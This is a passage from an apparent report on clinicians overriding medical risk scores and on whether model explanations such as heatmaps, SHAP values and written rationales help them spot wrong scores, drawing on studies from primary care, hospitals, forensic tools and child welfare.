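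| Harm of a missed case, compared with an unnecessary treatment | Upward overrides that must be right | Downward overrides that must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times as great | 20% | 80% |
| 9 times as great | 10% | 90% |

The 10% threshold for ovarian cancer surgery implies that missing a case does nine times as much harm as an unnecessary treatment. At that ratio, 150 upward overrides that are 60% right do as much good as avoiding 750 unnecessary treatments. If all 150 are downward and 60% are right, they do as much harm as 450 unnecessary treatments. A hospital that knows only that 60% of its overrides were right can't tell whether they helped.

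The 10% for upward overrides in the last row is the same treatment threshold. It applies whether the risk estimate comes from the score or the clinician, so an upward override is justified if more than 10% of similar patients would have the event.

### Primary-care clinicians in Oregon

A US federal programme called Comprehensive Primary Care Plus required some practices to sort their patients by risk with an algorithm and then have clinicians adjust the results. The practices offered high-risk patients extra help, such as a care manager to coordinate their treatment. In *Risk Stratification in Primary Care*, Ricci, Sachs and colleagues studied 47,940 patients at Oregon Health & Science University whose risk scores clinicians reviewed in the second half of 2018.

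The score came from an Epic model that estimates the chance of an emergency visit or hospital admission in the next year. The software showed this percentage along with a category from 0 to 4, where 2 meant a risk of 10% to 19%, 3 meant 20% to 59% and 4 meant 60% or more. Clinicians could raise or lower the category by one point or leave it alone. They lowered 7.5% of the scores and raised 6.8%. The researchers then compared both versions with what happened to the patients in 2019:

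| Outcome | AUC, Epic score | AUC, adjusted score | Share of these patients in category 4, Epic score | Share in category 4, adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visit | 0.684 | 0.689 | 13.6% | 14.9% |
| Hospital admission | 0.649 | 0.663 | 15.1% | 17.2% |
| Death | 0.721 | 0.753 | 20.2% | 26.2% |

All the differences were statistically significant but small. In 1,000 random pairs of one patient who made an emergency visit and one who didn't, the adjusted scores would rank about five more pairs correctly than the original scores. For death, they would rank 32 more correctly. Clinicians left 86% of the scores unchanged, so these averages understate the effect of the changes they did make. The AUCs are a fairer test than the shares in category 4, because moving more patients into the top category catches more events even if those patients are chosen at random.

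Nine of the clinicians explained their reasoning as they worked through their lists. One thought the score was too high for a woman who planned to hike at Machu Picchu. Another lowered a man's score from 2 to 1 because he worked for a pharmaceutical company and understood his illnesses well. The health record has no field for such facts.

Other clues, such as the patient's age and number of medicines, were already in the computer. Ricci and colleagues list neither among the model's inputs, which include Medicare coverage, recent hospital visits and twelve diagnoses. Clinicians were much more likely to raise the scores of patients who were over 65 or took more than ten medicines. A model that included this information might have captured part of the improvement without taking up clinicians' time. Age is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because the AUC for death also rose among patients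 aged 65 and over, from 0.686 to 0.710.

Counting outcomes alone is misleading, because whether an override was right depends on the patient's original risk category. Of the patients whose scores clinicians raised, 32% had an emergency visit, were admitted or died in the following year. That rate supports the override if the patients were moved from category 2 to category 3, but suggests they should have stayed in category 3 if they started there. Among patients whose scores clinicians lowered, 26% had one of these outcomes, which is more than the average for all patients. Lowering their scores could still have been right, since many of them probably started in a high category.

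### Hospital doctors and a mortality alert

*We want them to trust us, but can we trust them* (Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that had not yet passed peer review, reported less encouraging results. It studied hospitalists, doctors who look after patients only while they are in hospital. A deep-learning model alerted them when it estimated a patient's risk of death at 25% or more, to prompt a conversation about what the patient wanted from further treatment. The doctors could record whether they agreed.

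Doctors disagreed with 15.7% (about 287) of the 1,830 alerts they answered between December 2020 and December 2024. They disagreed more often when the patient was younger or less severely ill. The researchers compared two ways of narrowing the alerts to the patients most likely to die within 30 days. One kept only the alerts that doctors agreed with, and the other ignored the doctors and raised the threshold to 50%. Both had an AUC of about 0.55 to 0.57, only slightly better than chance.

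For a yes-or-no judgement, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. An AUC of 0.55 to 0.57 therefore means that doctors agreed with alerts about patients who died only 10 to 14 percentage points more often than with alerts about patients who survived. Doctors identified more of the deaths than the higher threshold did, but with more false alarms. That may be worthwhile if the alert leads only to a conversation. The comparison doesn't show whether doctors could distinguish between patients with the same score, which ExpertTest measures.

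### Why the two results differ

The hospitalists had a harder task because they judged only patients whose predicted risk was at least 25%. Oregon's clinicians reviewed scores for patients at every level of risk, from healthy young adults to people near the end of life, and such different patients are easy to rank. An AUC of 0.56 among the hospitalists' patients could therefore reflect the same skill as a much higher AUC across a whole clinic.

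The hospitalists could also override the model in only one direction, by rejecting an alert. The program gave them no way to flag a patient the model had missed. If missing a dying patient is the worse mistake, rejecting an alert is the kind of override that needs to be right most often. Oregon's clinicians could raise scores as well as lower them, so they could add patients whose problems the model had overlooked.

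How well a clinician knows the patient may matter too. A family doctor may have known a patient for years, while a hospitalist may have met the patient that morning. The clinicians in Oregon often gave reasons that depended on knowing the patient, such as how well the patient managed at home or any history of trauma.

But knowing the patient doesn't guarantee that a clinician will improve on the score. *Predictive Performance and Algorithmic Equity in a Comprehensive Primary Care Plus Two-Step* (Weissman, Crane-Droesch and colleagues, 2022) analysed 463,985 scores for 94,546 Medicare patients at the University of Pennsylvania, which took part in the same federal programme. The scores came from a different Epic model and ranged from 0 to 15. The outcome was an emergency visit or hospital admission within six months. Adjustments by primary-care clinicians made the predictions less accurate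 for both white and Black patients.

The one-point limit in Oregon may have prevented large mistakes, and Oregon's model may have left more for clinicians to add. Pennsylvania's patients were also older, with a median age of 71. Neither study tested these explanations.

*Primary care practices' ability to predict future risk of expenditures and hospitalization* (Dorr, Ross and colleagues, 2021) compared six other Oregon practices. Four practices where staff adjusted an algorithm's scores identified 36% of the patients who were later admitted to hospital, while a standard score based on age, sex and diagnoses would have identified 44%. A practice that relied on intuition alone identified 13%, while the standard score would have identified 30%. These last figures come from a single practice with 359 patients, so they are weak evidence about intuition in general. Practices whose staff thought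 highly of their own method did worse relative to the standard score than practices whose staff had doubts.

### Overrides of forensic risk tools

Prisons, probation services and forensic clinics have used risk checklists for decades, and many let staff change the result. In the US federal system, probation officers score each person on 15 factors, and the total determines how closely they supervise that person. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined 259,571 people under supervision. Officers overrode the result for 10.6% of them, nearly always to a higher risk level, and the adjusted levels predicted new arrests less well than the original ones. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) found a similar pattern among 40,539 people in Ontario. Staff there overrode 15.4% of the results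 and raised the risk level in 94.1% of those cases, and the adjusted levels generally predicted less well than the original ones.

Clinicians have not clearly done better than officers. At one outpatient programme for men convicted of sexual offences, clinicians overrode a ten-item checklist called the Static-99 for 30 men, raising the risk for 17 and lowering it for 13. Their final ratings predicted new sexual offences less well than the checklist did, although the numbers were small. Cohen and colleagues describe a Canadian study by Guay and Parent of a tool called the LS/CMI, in which most overrides lowered the risk level (144, compared with 93 that raised it). Predictions again became less accurate for the people whose risk levels were changed.

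Failing to supervise a dangerous person closely could be much worse than supervising a harmless one. That would justify a lower threshold for everybody with the same score, but not upward overrides for some of them, unless those people are more dangerous than the rest. In an earlier study of 58,524 people in the federal system, which Cohen and colleagues summarise, people with overrides reoffended at about the same rate as others with the same original risk level. Officers had apparently not identified the riskier people, although closer supervision may have prevented some offences and hidden a real difference.

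More than half of the federal overrides in the larger study also followed a policy about a type of case, most often sexual offences, rather than an officer's judgement about one person. Such a policy may reflect how serious a new offence would be, while the checklist predicts only whether the person will be arrested again for anything. Similarly, a doctor might admit a low-risk patient because a bleed at home would be catastrophic. Measuring how well either decision predicts the event doesn't show whether it served its purpose.

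### Screeners who saw miscalculated scores

In most of these studies, nobody knows which scores were wrong. An unusual exception comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the child-welfare hotline began using a risk score in August 2016 to help screeners decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. The software combined hundreds of pieces of administrative data into a score from 1 to 20. It was later found to have miscalculated some of the inputs, often by recording a zero where a family had a relevant history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen.

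When a child's estimated risk of removal from home was high enough, the software labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it. Screeners sent 66% of the cases with this label for investigation, compared with 57% of the cases that had it only because of the error. They therefore overrode the label more often when it was wrong, but still sent most of these families for investigation.

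Screeners did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The visits that followed supported their choices. Child-welfare staff opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, but for only 15% of the other investigated families in that score range. When the displayed score was too high, screeners showed little sign of noticing except in the highest range.

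This is encouraging evidence that people can catch errors caused by faulty inputs, which are the easiest kind to correct. The screeners could hear the caller's account and open the records the software should have used. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. A nurse who can read the chart behind a sepsis score has a similar chance of catching a wrong value, but a new nurse who has always worked with the score may be less likely to check.

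The study doesn't show that screeners realised the scores were wrong. They may have formed an opinion from the call and the records and given the score little weight, which would produce the same pattern. The study also doesn't show that they knew anything the correct score would have left out, because the researchers treated that score as the right answer.

### Why overrides are hard to grade

When nobody can recalculate the right score, treatment can hide the fact that an override was correct, just as it can make an accurate score look too high. Suppose a score gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of hospital admission, and their doctor correctly raises it to 40%. A care manager then helps them, which prevents a quarter of the 40 expected admissions. Thirty patients are admitted, as the original score predicted, so the doctor's override appears to have added nothing.

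This problem could have hidden good overrides in both Oregon and Pennsylvania, since both used the scores to direct extra help. Weissman and colleagues acknowledge that such programmes may have affected their outcomes. For the hospitalists, the bias could instead make agreement with an alert look more accurate than it was. When they agreed with one, they were much more likely to refer the patient to palliative care or change the resuscitation instructions. A patient who chooses not to have intensive treatment may die sooner, so a doctor's agreement could contribute to a death that is then counted as showing the doctor was right.

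When a doctor dismisses an alert and gives no treatment, the patient's outcome reflects the untreated risk. This makes downward overrides easier to judge than upward ones, although bedside information may be most useful for upward overrides.

Clinicians' reasons matter as well, and records seldom include them. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, list five sources of disagreement with a system that recommends treatments:

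- The clinician knows something about the patient that the system doesn't.
- The clinician has the same facts but judges them differently.
- There is no time or staff to carry out the recommendation now.
- A local protocol requires something else.
- The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation.

Clinicians in the Oregon study also had mixed motives. Some told interviewers they occasionally raised a score to get a patient extra help, regardless of the patient's risk. Others left a score alone because they saw no way to prevent the event, as with one patient's unpredictable bowel obstructions. The researchers had to grade all of these choices as predictions.

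### Comparing errors case by case

A hospital can avoid some of these problems by measuring clinicians and software separately before it puts them together. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose such a test for language models that suggest diagnoses. Clinicians record their own diagnosis and plan for each case before seeing the model's answer. Evaluators run a fixed version of the model on the same information, then compare both answers with an agreed reference. Sorting the cases by who was right shows whether the model fails on the same patients as the clinicians or on different ones. The authors give a hypothetical example with 1,000 cases:

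| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 |

Of 1,000 cases, the clinicians are wrong in 95 and the model in 75. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about seven cases (0.095 × 0.075 × 1,000). They are both wrong in 15, about twice as many, probably because some cases are hard for both. Software engineers found the same problem in the 1980s, when 27 independently written versions of a program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated.

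The table also shows what overrides could achieve. If each case has only two possible answers, the clinician and the model disagree in 140 cases, and the clinician is right in 60 of them, or 43%. With equal costs, that is below the break-even point:

| How the hospital settles disagreements | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always follow the clinician | 905 |
| Always follow the model | 925 |
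| Always pick whichever is right | 985 |

If clinicians at this hospital overrode the model every time they disagreed with it, decisions would get worse, because the model is right in 80 of the 140 disagreements and the clinicians are right in 60. To benefit from the clinicians' 60 correct answers, the hospital needs a way of choosing between the two answers that is right in more than 80 disagreements, or 57%. Amoei and colleagues suggest sending each disagreement to a second clinician who works independently. That clinician would have to be right more than 57% of the time on cases that a competent first reader got wrong more often than right.

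The audit needs many cases to rule out an excess of shared errors with confidence. In the paper's suggested example, a hospital would reject a model if shared errors were more than 1.2 times as common as chance would predict. At the error rates in that example, a clinician and a model whose errors were unrelated would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

Applying the audit to a risk score would be harder still because, unlike a diagnosis, a 12% risk of sepsis can't be judged right or wrong from one patient. The hospital could ask clinicians for their own estimates before they see the score, then convert the estimates and the score into decisions at the same threshold, but it would still have to compare those decisions with outcomes that treatment had altered. The proposal remains untested even for language models, and Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital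 that has published these four counts for its own cases.

### Training a model on overrides

Singh and colleagues, who work for the company Altitude, see overrides as a way to improve the software. Developers already train language models on people's preferences between possible answers. A clinician who rejects a recommendation and chooses another treatment provides a similar comparison, and the patient's later health can help show whether the override was right.

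A model trained on clinicians' choices may learn their limitations along with their knowledge. Singh and colleagues imagine a system that recommends an effective heart-failure drug to 50 primary-care clinicians, 35 of whom override it because they aren't confident about starting the drug themselves. A model trained only to match their choices would stop recommending the drug, although the recommendation was right and the clinicians needed support to follow it. The paper calls this suppression bias.

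A sepsis score could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose 12 of 100 alerts are true and tired staff dismiss half of all alerts without checking the patient. On average, six of the dismissed alerts will be true. If the developers label every dismissed alert as a false alarm and retrain the model, it will give lower scores to patients like those six. Staff may then receive no alert for the next such patient, so they will have nothing to override and the developers will have no new evidence of the mistake.

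Singh and colleagues propose to estimate each clinician's ability in each area of medicine and give more weight to overrides by those who are better at it. They have not yet reported results that validate the method. The method depends on inferring ability and motive from patterns of behaviour, since clinicians don't say when an override reflects a lack of confidence. If the developers misread a specialist's justified objections as inexperience, the model would discount the most useful corrections.

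A more cautious approach is to use overrides to find information that the model lacks and then test that information against outcomes. Ricci and colleagues suggest building the factors that clinicians consider into later versions of the algorithm. In Oregon, for example, developers could add the number of medicines to the model and check whether predictions of hospital admission improve, without assuming that the clinicians who raised those patients' scores were right.

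## Do explanations help clinicians spot a wrong score?

A score of 12% on its own gives a clinician almost nothing to check, so many developers add an explanation, which is any display meant to show why the model gave its output. US regulators have encouraged this by asking developers to let clinicians review a model's reasoning, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. For an explanation to prevent a mistake, the clinician has to read it, notice that something is wrong with it and then reject the score. Nagendran and colleagues describe these steps and point to evidence that clinicians can notice a problem with the explanation and still not reject the score.

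### What the screen can show

Some models need no separate explanation because people can read the model itself. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, use a generalised additive model, in which every input has its own curve and the model adds up the values it reads off the curves:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

Here *p* is the patient's risk, *b* is a starting value that reflects the average risk, and each *f* is the curve for one input. (The full version also has terms for a few pairs of inputs.) The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, so a contribution of +1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The model estimates the risk that a patient with pneumonia will die, which happened to about one patient in ten. It gives an 86-year-old +0.35 for age. The other contributions in this example are invented:

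| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value (a risk of 10%) | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Very low diastolic blood pressure | +0.90 |
| History of asthma | −0.25 |
| Total (a risk of 23%) | −1.20 |

A more complex model's estimate doesn't divide so neatly among its inputs, so software has to calculate a division afterwards. The best-known method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), measures how much the estimate changes when each input is added, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a model estimates a 5% risk with no information about the patient, 10% given only that she is confused, 15% given only that her blood pressure is low, and 40% given both. Confusion raises the estimate by 5 points if it is added first and 25 if it is added second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 15. Low blood pressure gets 20 by the same method, and these add to the starting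 5 to make 40.

The contributions add up to the score, but they are easy to misuse. A nurse who finds that the patient isn't confused might subtract the 15 points for confusion and arrive at 25%. The model would have given 15%, because most of the rise came from the combination of factors.

For images, the usual explanation is a heatmap, which colours the regions that most affected the model's output. Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, often highlights a broad area rather than a precise structure. Related methods can produce quite different maps after a small change to the image, according to *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*.

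Other systems retrieve similar past cases or ask a language model to write a rationale. Either method can produce support for the model's prediction even when the prediction is wrong. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports skin-diagnosis experiments that used both. The software retrieved only images with the same label as its prediction, so when it wrongly called a harmless mole a melanoma, it showed pictures of melanomas beside it. The language model also wrote its text to support the prediction. For one harmless but irregular mole, it matched the mole's features to the textbook signs of melanoma.

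### What reviewers found in a readable model

People who argue for readable models usually cite the pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a low risk. The example comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients hospitals could safely treat at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers also tested a system that expressed its predictions as rules, and one rule was that asthma lowers the risk of death. The system learned this rule because, as described earlier, hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care.

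The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining a network without the asthma input, but they didn't use the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive care, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers used logistic regression instead.

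Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to 14,199 patients from the same project. Reviewers could look at each of its 56 terms as a graph. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. As with asthma, the likely reason is that these patients get care sooner and get more of it. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, but the rule-based system had no rule that would have revealed it.

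Reviewers can repair such a model by deleting a term or redrawing its curve. In the example above, deleting the asthma term raises the risk from 23% to 28%, and changing it to +0.25 raises the risk to 33%. Reviewers can't tell from the data which change is right, because the data mostly come from asthma patients who got intensive care, so experts have to choose a value based on what they know of the disease. Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who presumably want to know what will happen to patients under their usual care.

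A doctor looking at one patient's score is much less likely than the reviewers to catch the fault. She sees only what each term contributed to that patient's score, and perhaps not every term. Caruana and colleagues' second model predicted hospital readmission and had more than 4,000 terms. For each patient, they listed the terms from the one that raised the risk most to the one that lowered it most, and printed the top six. A term that wrongly lowers the risk would be near the bottom of such a list. Even if the doctor found it, her override would protect only that patient, whereas the reviewers' repair corrects the score for every later patient with asthma.

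Such a list is more useful for combining the score with what a clinician learns at the bedside. One patient had a 93% risk of readmission, and the four largest contributions were all counts of earlier hospital stays (ever, in the last year, in the last six months and in the last three). Together they tripled the odds. If a doctor knew that most of those stays were for a course of treatment that had now ended, the list would give her a reason to discount all four counts, which the 93% alone would not.

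### A fault that clinicians should have noticed

The largest direct test of explanations appeared in *JAMA* in December 2023. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They had no AI for the first two cases, an AI model's ratings for the next six, and advice from a hypothetical colleague for the ninth. The Hospitalist reports that 226 participants saw a heatmap of the X-ray with the AI's ratings, and 231 saw the ratings alone.

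Some of the ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps showed that it was responding to something irrelevant, such as low bone density. Without AI, clinicians were right in 73% of their judgements. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the other results:

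| | Ratings alone | Ratings with a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, mainly because they diagnosed conditions that the patients didn't have. Heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of those points, but Healthcare Dive reports that the difference was not statistically significant. Heatmaps may still have helped slightly, but a gain of that size would undo only about a fifth of the loss. They also raised accuracy by 1.5 points with the standard model. If clinicians had been using heatmaps to tell good ratings from bad ones, the gain should have been much larger with the biased model than with the standard one.

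Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had considered the faults obvious, because the model relied entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness. But a heatmap over the bones doesn't identify age as the factor. A clinician has to work out that the model is responding to thin bones, that thin bones are a sign of old age, and that the model is therefore diagnosing pneumonia from the patient's age. Two thirds of the participants had not known that AI could be systematically biased against groups of patients, so many had no reason to start reasoning this way. A plain statement such as "age 84: strongly raises the likelihood of pneumonia" might have exposed the fault better, but the trial tested only heatmaps.

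The trial's participants were also younger than average, took the survey online and were not specialists in reading X-rays. On a ward, they could have examined the patient but would have had less time. According to an editorial published with the trial and quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, time pressure would probably make such errors worse.

### Explanations that physicians liked but didn't search

In the simulated intensive-care ward, each recommended dose also came with four explanations on the same screen: a sentence on how much better the dose was than the alternatives, the predicted change in the patient's risk of death, the five most important inputs, and the three past cases that had influenced the recommendation most. In the eye-tracking data that Nagendran and colleagues analysed, each explanation received an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe.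 The study had only 19 physicians, too few to show whether this difference was real. Almost all the extra attention to unsafe advice went to the recommended dose.

Afterwards the physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness. Their ratings of each type of explanation were unrelated to how much they had looked at it. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, the clinicians who thought aloud about sepsis treatment also rated their software as more useful when it came with explanations. A hospital that surveys its staff about an explanation will therefore learn whether they like it, but not whether it helps them catch errors.

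In the experiment, each patient's explanations were identical whether the dose was safe or unsafe, so physicians couldn't have used them to tell which it was. The study can show that physicians didn't turn to explanations when the advice looked wrong, but it can't show what would have happened if the explanations had contained a clue.

Nagendran and colleagues cite other work that did vary the quality of explanations. In an experiment with people who weren't clinicians, advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Participants may have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign that the advice was sound. In another study, explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations for antidepressants.

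### Written reasons for doctors and for everyone else

Language models can now produce a fluent rationale for any prediction, which makes the same problem more pressing. *Nature Medicine* published the skin-diagnosis study by Xu and colleagues in August 2026, and their earlier preprint gives the details. In one experiment, 623 members of the public decided whether a photograph showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, with and without a model that was right about 10 of every 12 images. Each person saw its predictions in one of four forms. The table shows how many percentage points each form added to or took away from their accuracy:

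| Display | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the model was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as one would expect if they made people follow the model more without helping them judge it. Written text had the strongest effect, and its advantage over heatmaps and similar images was more noticeable when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

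Even so, the group with written explanations improved most overall, by 7.7 points, because the model was usually right. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding an explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the model was wrong. By these figures, explanations would raise average accuracy for any model that is right more than about 58% of the time. Choosing by average accuracy alone would therefore favour them, even though they leave people least accurate on the images where they need their own judgement.

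In the other experiment, 153 primary-care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. The prediction alone raised the share of correct first answers by about 26 percentage points, and the written explanation raised it by about 18. Clinicians did best with the prediction alone, as news reports said, but the 8-point difference was not statistically significant.

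Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, so they catch bad explanations. This is plausible, and medical students doing the same task relied on the model more than the physicians did. But without AI, the physicians' first answer was right for only 11.5% of the images. Wrong advice can reduce accuracy only by changing an answer that would have been right, and the physicians had few of those, so the result is weaker evidence that they resisted wrong advice than it seems.

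The one benefit of written explanations was that the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08), and this held when the model was wrong. A doctor who is less confident in a wrong answer may be more willing to ask a colleague, but the physicians in the experiment could not consult anyone.

Step-by-step explanations helped radiologists more in an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, either with no help or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a short answer. A list of five possible diagnoses,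 each with reasons, produced no significant improvement even though it was slightly longer than the step-by-step text, so length alone doesn't explain the benefit.

According to the paper, the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. But part of the gain may have come from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it answered briefly (75%). Radiologists who copied its answers would have gained 5 percentage points from this difference.

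### Why better accuracy isn't enough

Several other studies favour explanations, at least slightly. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis*, dermatologists were 2.8 points more accurate with explanations than with the same kind of AI without them. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

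An explanation can raise clinicians' average accuracy while making them worse at catching the system's errors. Suppose a system is right for 90 of 100 patients and each decision has two options. Clinicians accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so they make 72 + 6 = 78 correct decisions. If a persuasive explanation raises those acceptance rates to 90% and 60%, they make 81 + 4 = 85 correct decisions, but they catch only four of the ten errors instead of six. Patients may be worse off overall if the additional missed errors include the most dangerous cases.

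A study can show whether explanations help clinicians spot a wrong score only if it reports results separately for right and wrong advice, and many don't or can't. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, as its authors acknowledge. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for bedside imaging and found none that checked whether clinicians understood an explanation or decided differently because of it.

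### Showing what went into the score

A more modest display would leave out the model's reasons and show which inputs it used, how old they were and which were missing. Take the confused patient with a sepsis score of 12%:

| What the screen shows | What the nurse can do |
|---|---|
| Blood pressure 118/70, ten minutes ago | Check that it still holds |
| White blood cell count, 14 hours ago | Ask whether a new test is due |
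| Lactate: no result, treated as normal | Ask for the test |
| Mental state: not used | Take the confusion into account herself |

Each row gives the nurse a fact that she can check without understanding the model. Missing values deserve particular attention because software has to put something in their place. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, the code for a value that staff had not measured or had assumed to be normal. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with no blood urea result, probably because doctors seldom order the test for people who look well. If the laboratory lost a very ill patient's sample, the model's risk score would be too low, and only a screen that marks the result as missing would reveal the error.

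There is some experimental support for the idea from outside medicine. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong had people forecast the demand for products with an algorithm's help. The participants sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to give the algorithm's forecast the same weight every time:

final estimate = *w* × algorithm's estimate + (1 − *w*) × own estimate,

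with *w* hardly changing from case to case. Consider a nurse who does this with *w* = 0.5 for two patients whose scores are both 12%. About one of them she knows nothing that the score leaves out, but her own guess is 20%, so she ends at 16% when she should have stayed at 12%. The other is confused, and she correctly puts the risk at 29%. She ends at 20.5%, far too low. Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used helped them to depart from it in the right cases, even though they still couldn't see how it worked.

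Explanations may help less than expected, because radiologists who read X-rays with an algorithm counted the same evidence twice even though they knew what the algorithm used. Double-counting was easier to avoid in the forecasting task because the extra information was separate from the algorithm's inputs. A patient's confusion is harder to account for because it overlaps with low blood pressure, which the score already uses.

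Too much detail can also make errors harder to spot. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked members of the public to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Participants who could see the model's inputs and the weight of each were better at predicting its output than those who saw less, but worse at noticing when it was badly wrong about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected information overload. By that reasoning, a screen that listed all 66 features of the newer Epic model with their times could hide the one out-of-date result that mattered. It would be safer to show only the missing or old data and a short list of important bedside findings that the score doesn't use.

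### Readable models or better testing?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should build models people can read from the start, instead of trying to explain unreadable ones. She argues that an explanation produced afterwards can't match the model completely, because if it did, it could replace the model. If the explanation is wrong about what the model does for one patient in ten, a doctor can't tell whether the current patient is one of them. She also points out that people can hardly combine outside facts with a score when they don't know which facts it already takes into account, which is the difficulty the nurse faces with the confused patient.

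For data in table form, the results of Caruana and colleagues support Rudin against the usual objection that readable models predict less well. On pneumonia, their additive model had an AUC of 0.858, the highest of the five methods they compared. On readmission, its AUC was 0.783, almost the same as that of the best unreadable method. But a model with 4,000 terms is readable only in principle, and an X-ray has no list of meaningful inputs to draw curves for. The transparent model in the apartment experiment was simple enough to meet Rudin's standard, yet people still missed its worst mistakes.

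Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam share her distrust of explanations added afterwards but draw a different conclusion. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), they argue that such explanations can describe roughly how a system works in general but are unreliable for a single patient. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but viewers have to guess which features there mattered, and they tend to assume it was the ones they would have looked for themselves. The *JAMA* trial, published two years later, fits this account. Ghassemi and her colleagues would have hospitals rely on thorough testing of each model, including on patients from elsewhere, instead of requiring explanations.

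*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* replies that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's workings. A rough idea of how the score responds to different patients may help doctors use it better. This view has modest support from the step-by-step reasoning that helped the radiologists, but the biased X-ray models are evidence against it.

The error in the asthma example would have been hard to catch by testing the model on patient records. The hospitals that supplied the test data had also sent patients with asthma to intensive care, so giving these patients a low risk made the model look more accurate. The same would have happened with data from another hospital that had the same policy. People found the fault by reading a model. A trial in which doctors used the scores to decide whom to send home could also have exposed it, but only after some patients with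 asthma had gone without the care that was keeping them alive.

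## Can the system tell clinicians which patients need their judgement?

Clinicians who are given an explanation of a score must still find its errors themselves, and they often miss them. Developers have therefore tried to make the software flag the patients for whom its score is least reliable. The software can show how uncertain a score is, withhold the score, leave the case entirely to a clinician, or combine the clinician's opinion with its own estimate.

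### Showing how uncertain a score is

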